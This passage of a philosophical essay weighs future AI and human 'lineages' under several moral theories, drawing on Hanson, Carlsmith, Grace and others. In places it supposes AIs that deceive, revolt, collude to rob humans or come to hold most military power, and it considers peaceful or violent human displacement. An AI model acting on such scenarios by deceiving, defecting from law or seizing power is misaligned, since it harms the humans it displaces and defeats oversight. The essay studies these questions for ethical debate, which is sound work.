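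Persson and Savulescu (2024) argue in *On the prospects of longtermism* that harming is generally much easier than helping. A driver could kill many people in a crowd on any day, but can hardly ever save that many. The loyal clans could therefore do great damage to outsiders as a means or a side effect of looking after their own, even if nobody wanted to cause harm for its own sake. Devotion to one's own doesn't by itself justify attacks on others. A parent may feed a daughter before a stranger's child, but may not steal that child's food. Humans cherished by one of the clans might still be tempted to approve of it.

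In the boundless circle, society has a fund of 10 trillion units a year, enough to give each human 1,000, but divides it equally among the humans and the ten trillion workers, so each gets about 1 unit. If the workers feel nothing, nearly all of the fund is wasted, and humans could reasonably object to being poor for the sake of things that have no interests. If the workers can suffer, they also have a claim on the fund, though not necessarily to equal shares. In either case, the defender of special ties would object if parents could no longer do more for their children than for a worker program.

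The judges therefore agree more than their theories might suggest. None of them approves of attacks on outsiders or would leave humans in poverty to support things that feel nothing. They disagree most about peaceful societies that abandon the weak, and the consequentialist's verdict on them depends on facts about consciousness that nobody yet knows.

### Is it prejudice to fear AI descendants?

Hanson suspects that much of our concern about whether humans stay in charge is in-group bias. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, written after a series of recorded conversations about AI risk, he argues that how partial people feel toward humans over AIs best explains their disagreements. More partial people also tend to expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and likely to revolt, and to value AI experiences less. People who are partial to their own nation tend to hold similar beliefs about foreigners. Hanson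 takes this pattern as evidence that partiality drives the beliefs, but grants that causation can run both ways. Someone with good evidence that AIs were dangerous would also want humans to stay in charge.

Hanson also argues that AIs are literally our descendants. In his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he explains that most of what shapes human behavior has passed through culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years, and that we are now giving AIs our culture, including tendencies to value love, art, law and liberty. Evolution made us wary of strange rivals who live alongside us, but it also inclined us to indulge our descendants, even strange ones. On this view, people who fear AIs for their strangeness are applying the wrong instinct. Hanson compares them to someone who would stop anyone from leaving Earth because people in space might eventually outnumber those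 who stayed.

This argument depends heavily on the word "descendant". In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson uses it for any similar thing that one causes to exist and that tends to produce more of the same. A novel can count, and a pebble that someone kicks into other pebbles barely counts. A commenter replied that people care about particular individuals and about traits they share with other humans, not about descendants as such. The debunking arguments also showed that selection favoring an attitude is not evidence that the attitude is right.

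Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs Hanson's charge in three steps:

1. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill, steal and overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless.
2. Neither of these beliefs is true.
3. The extra fear is therefore arbitrary partiality toward one's own group.

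Carlsmith thinks the argument depends mainly on the second step. Hanson expects AIs to resemble us because companies will design them to fill human roles, and he expects law to restrain them as it restrains us. Carlsmith replies that a system can do a human job without having human values, and that laws protecting humans may not hold if AIs have most of the military power. Some differences are also good reasons for fear. It isn't bigotry to keep weapons away from a neighbor who likes to murder people. And many of the people most worried about AI would readily give moral weight to a conscious AI's suffering.

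Hanson also argues that human values will change enormously even without AI, and mostly not because of better reasoning. He points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith answers that this is a poor test, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. Beings who wanted to maximize suffering would also be glad that we hadn't prevented them from existing. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves, after reflection, would be glad that they hadn't made us more like them. If we could convince Aristotle that slavery is wrong, he would be glad that he hadn't stopped later generations from abolishing it. But if reasoning has little to do with how values change, as Hanson believes, the Greeks might be horrified by us however long they reflected, and we might be just as horrified by our own descendants.

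This seems to be a reason to control the values of future humans as well as AIs, which Carlsmith admits makes him uncomfortable. Hanson's charge therefore still has some merit. It is fair to ask how a lineage treats others and whether its members have lives worth living, but unfair to condemn it merely for having a different history or body.

### Is peaceful conduct without care enough?

Hanson believes that law and competition, rather than fellow feeling, keep the peace among humans and among powerful organizations. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he asks us to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire in. We would want good things to buy and protection from thieves, but we wouldn't need the locals to share our values. Humans among far more capable AIs would be like retirees, with savings and property but few skills to sell. He thinks we could live comfortably in whatever strange world the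 AIs made if they used the same law with us as among themselves.

That would make the trading league much better for humans. They would still be outside the AIs' moral circles, but the AIs would cooperate with them and they could keep their homes. *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that trade, contracts and treaties already let people live alongside strangers they feel little empathy for. Hanson concedes that some dangers remain, including war, theft and being outbid by richer neighbors. When cars replaced horses, most horses could no longer earn enough to cover their keep. Unlike horses, humans can own property, but they would need to own the right things. If their savings grew by 3 percent a year and AI wealth by 10 percent, human wealth relative to AI wealth would halve about every ten years. Landowners might do well, but renters could lose their homes without anyone breaking a law.

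Whether the AIs would keep obeying such a law is a separate question. Katja Grace's *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* describes law as an agreement by a large majority to side with anyone whom a stronger group tries to dominate. Even if nobody feels compassion, self-interest could hold the agreement together, because anyone who tries to organize a defection risks exposure and punishment, and anyone who joins in robbing one group has to worry that their own group will be robbed next.

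Suppose a lineage would gain 1 unit by helping to rob humans and would lose 100 if others later robbed it. It should refuse if joining in raises the chance of the later robbery by more than 1 percentage point. But when humans and AIs are clearly distinguished, each lineage may expect only humans to be robbed. If it thinks joining in raises its own risk by only 0.1 percentage points, it expects to lose 0.1 units and gain 1. Grace therefore recommends mixing humans and AIs as much as possible and avoiding separate laws for them. Hanson also wants both to live intermingled under the same institutions.

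Even if law protected humans perfectly, it would protect others only as far as lawmakers chose. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) proposes a law-first approach to aligning AI, but an AI that followed the law faithfully would inherit its omissions. The worker programs own nothing, and if the law treated them as property, their owners could legally make them suffer. In *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, Grace makes the related point that trading with the world economy is useful, but it would be far better if the world economy most wanted to please you.

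Carlsmith's position is between these two. He imagines people who obey every law and respect everyone's rights, but who want to spend all their money on paperclips. Liberal tolerance gives others no reason to attack them or stop them from filling their own garages with paperclips. Carlsmith thinks being nice also involves giving weight, for its own sake, to what others want, including minds with very different values. A future in which everyone obeys the law could still be bleak, because the law doesn't require anyone to feel love or joy.

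So if a lineage behaves peacefully, violence against it is unjustified, but its peacefulness alone isn't enough reason to hope it wins. The contractualist might accept a league that respected human rights and made sure its workers didn't suffer. The consequentialist would still ask how well its members lived, and someone who judges by character would still find something missing in a society that spared the weak only because the law required it.

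### Does it matter how the winners won?

Suppose the caring federation could arise in two ways. In one history, customers and allies prefer kind lineages, which grow faster until the ruthless ones are a tiny minority. In the other, the federation's founders kill a billion members of rival lineages, take their hardware and then create generous descendants. After a thousand generations, the two federations are identical. Is the second one worth less?

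The consequentialist counts the billion deaths as a terrible loss, but doesn't think they make the surviving lives any less good. The contractualist holds that the victims had a right not to be killed, whatever followed, and that any survivors may have a claim to what the founders took. A defender of special ties might care a great deal whether the dead were our own grandchildren or strangers. The judge of character would condemn the founders, but have no reason to condemn a gentle descendant who had learned what they did and wanted to make amends.

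Most people already think this way about human history. Nearly everyone alive probably has ancestors who took land by force, and few of us think this makes our love for our children worthless. But that love doesn't justify the conquests either. If people exist because of a massacre, their gratitude for existing is not evidence in its favor, for the reason Carlsmith gave about the Greeks.

Selection doesn't always involve killing. A lineage can become a smaller share of the population while its members live long and happy lives, because another lineage has more descendants. Carlsmith would think it a catastrophic waste if lovers of paperclips came to own most of the universe through honest work and fair trade, but he would consider it a very different kind of wrong from killing everyone else and taking their property.

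Humans could also go extinct peacefully. *Should The Future Be Human?* describes AIs and cyborgs who settle the galaxy and remember humans fondly, while the humans either stay on Earth or die out because they come to prefer artificial partners to real relationships. Barnett thinks extinction caused by AI would be bad mainly because it would kill everyone alive at the time, which wouldn't apply if people stopped having children. He calls it speciesist to value humanity's survival over and above the lives of individual people. A defender of special ties may reply that people can love a community and want it to continue, as members of a small nation might mourn the end of their language even if nobody had wronged them.

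How a lineage won is also evidence of how it is likely to behave next. A federation whose founders killed their rivals may do the same to the next weak group it meets, unless its values have really changed. Even fair competition could eventually undermine the values we like. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicts that after enough selection our descendants will knowingly value having more descendants above all else, and calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. The prediction is hard to reconcile with his hope that AIs will carry on our love of art and liberty, since those traits would last only if they helped lineages reproduce. He sees no way to avoid this outcome except for a strong civilization-wide government to stop evolution or slow it drastically, and he thinks the resulting risk of stagnation and decay would be too great. Someone who values the caring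 federation mainly for its kindness might accept that risk.

### Is a wider circle always better?

Anthis and Paez argue that humanity should widen its moral circle, ideally to include every sentient being. Their argument needs only the claims that all sentient beings matter at least somewhat, because our actions can make their lives better or worse, and that people now ignore the interests of many of them. They also think that concern for one group can encourage concern for others. William Wilberforce, for example, campaigned against slavery and helped found the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. People who are prejudiced against other races also tend to be prejudiced against animals, though this correlation doesn't show that reducing one prejudice would reduce the other.

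Christiano has argued against making such advocacy a priority, because people may change their values when they reflect, so persuading them now might achieve little, and because when values conflict, one side may gain only at the other's expense. Anthis and Paez also consider the objection that a society could expand its circle too far and share limited resources with beings who have no real claim to them, leaving less for those who do. This happens in the boundless circle if the workers feel nothing.

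They answer that when we are unsure which moral view is right, we should judge each option under every view and give more weight to the views more likely to be correct, and that including all sentient beings does well by this standard. They add that people have wrongly excluded others far more often than they have wrongly included them. Gwern's examples make this claim less certain. If gods don't exist, ancient societies gave a great deal of treasure and land to beings with no interests. Past mistakes are also an uncertain guide to artificial minds, because companies could design a program to seem to suffer when it doesn't, or to show no sign of suffering when it does.

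A probability can still guide action. Suppose that sparing a worker program uses 1 unit of resources and would prevent suffering worth 50 units if the program can suffer. At a 10 percent chance that it can suffer, the expected benefit is 5 units, so sparing it is worthwhile. At a 1 percent chance, the expected benefit is 0.5 units, and the resources would do more good elsewhere.

Including someone also doesn't require giving them an equal share. If each worker needed 0.1 units of electricity a year to have a good life, all ten trillion would use 1 trillion units of the fund. That would leave 900 units for each human, compared with 1,000 if the workers got nothing. The boundless circle goes wrong mainly because its members' shares don't depend on what they need.

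A wider circle can also contain interests that conflict. Someone who values both wild animals and untouched wilderness may have to choose between them, because preventing the animals' suffering could mean transforming the places where they live. Caring about a being doesn't mean giving it power or granting all its wishes. A society could count a sadistic AI's pain as a loss and still stop it from torturing anyone.
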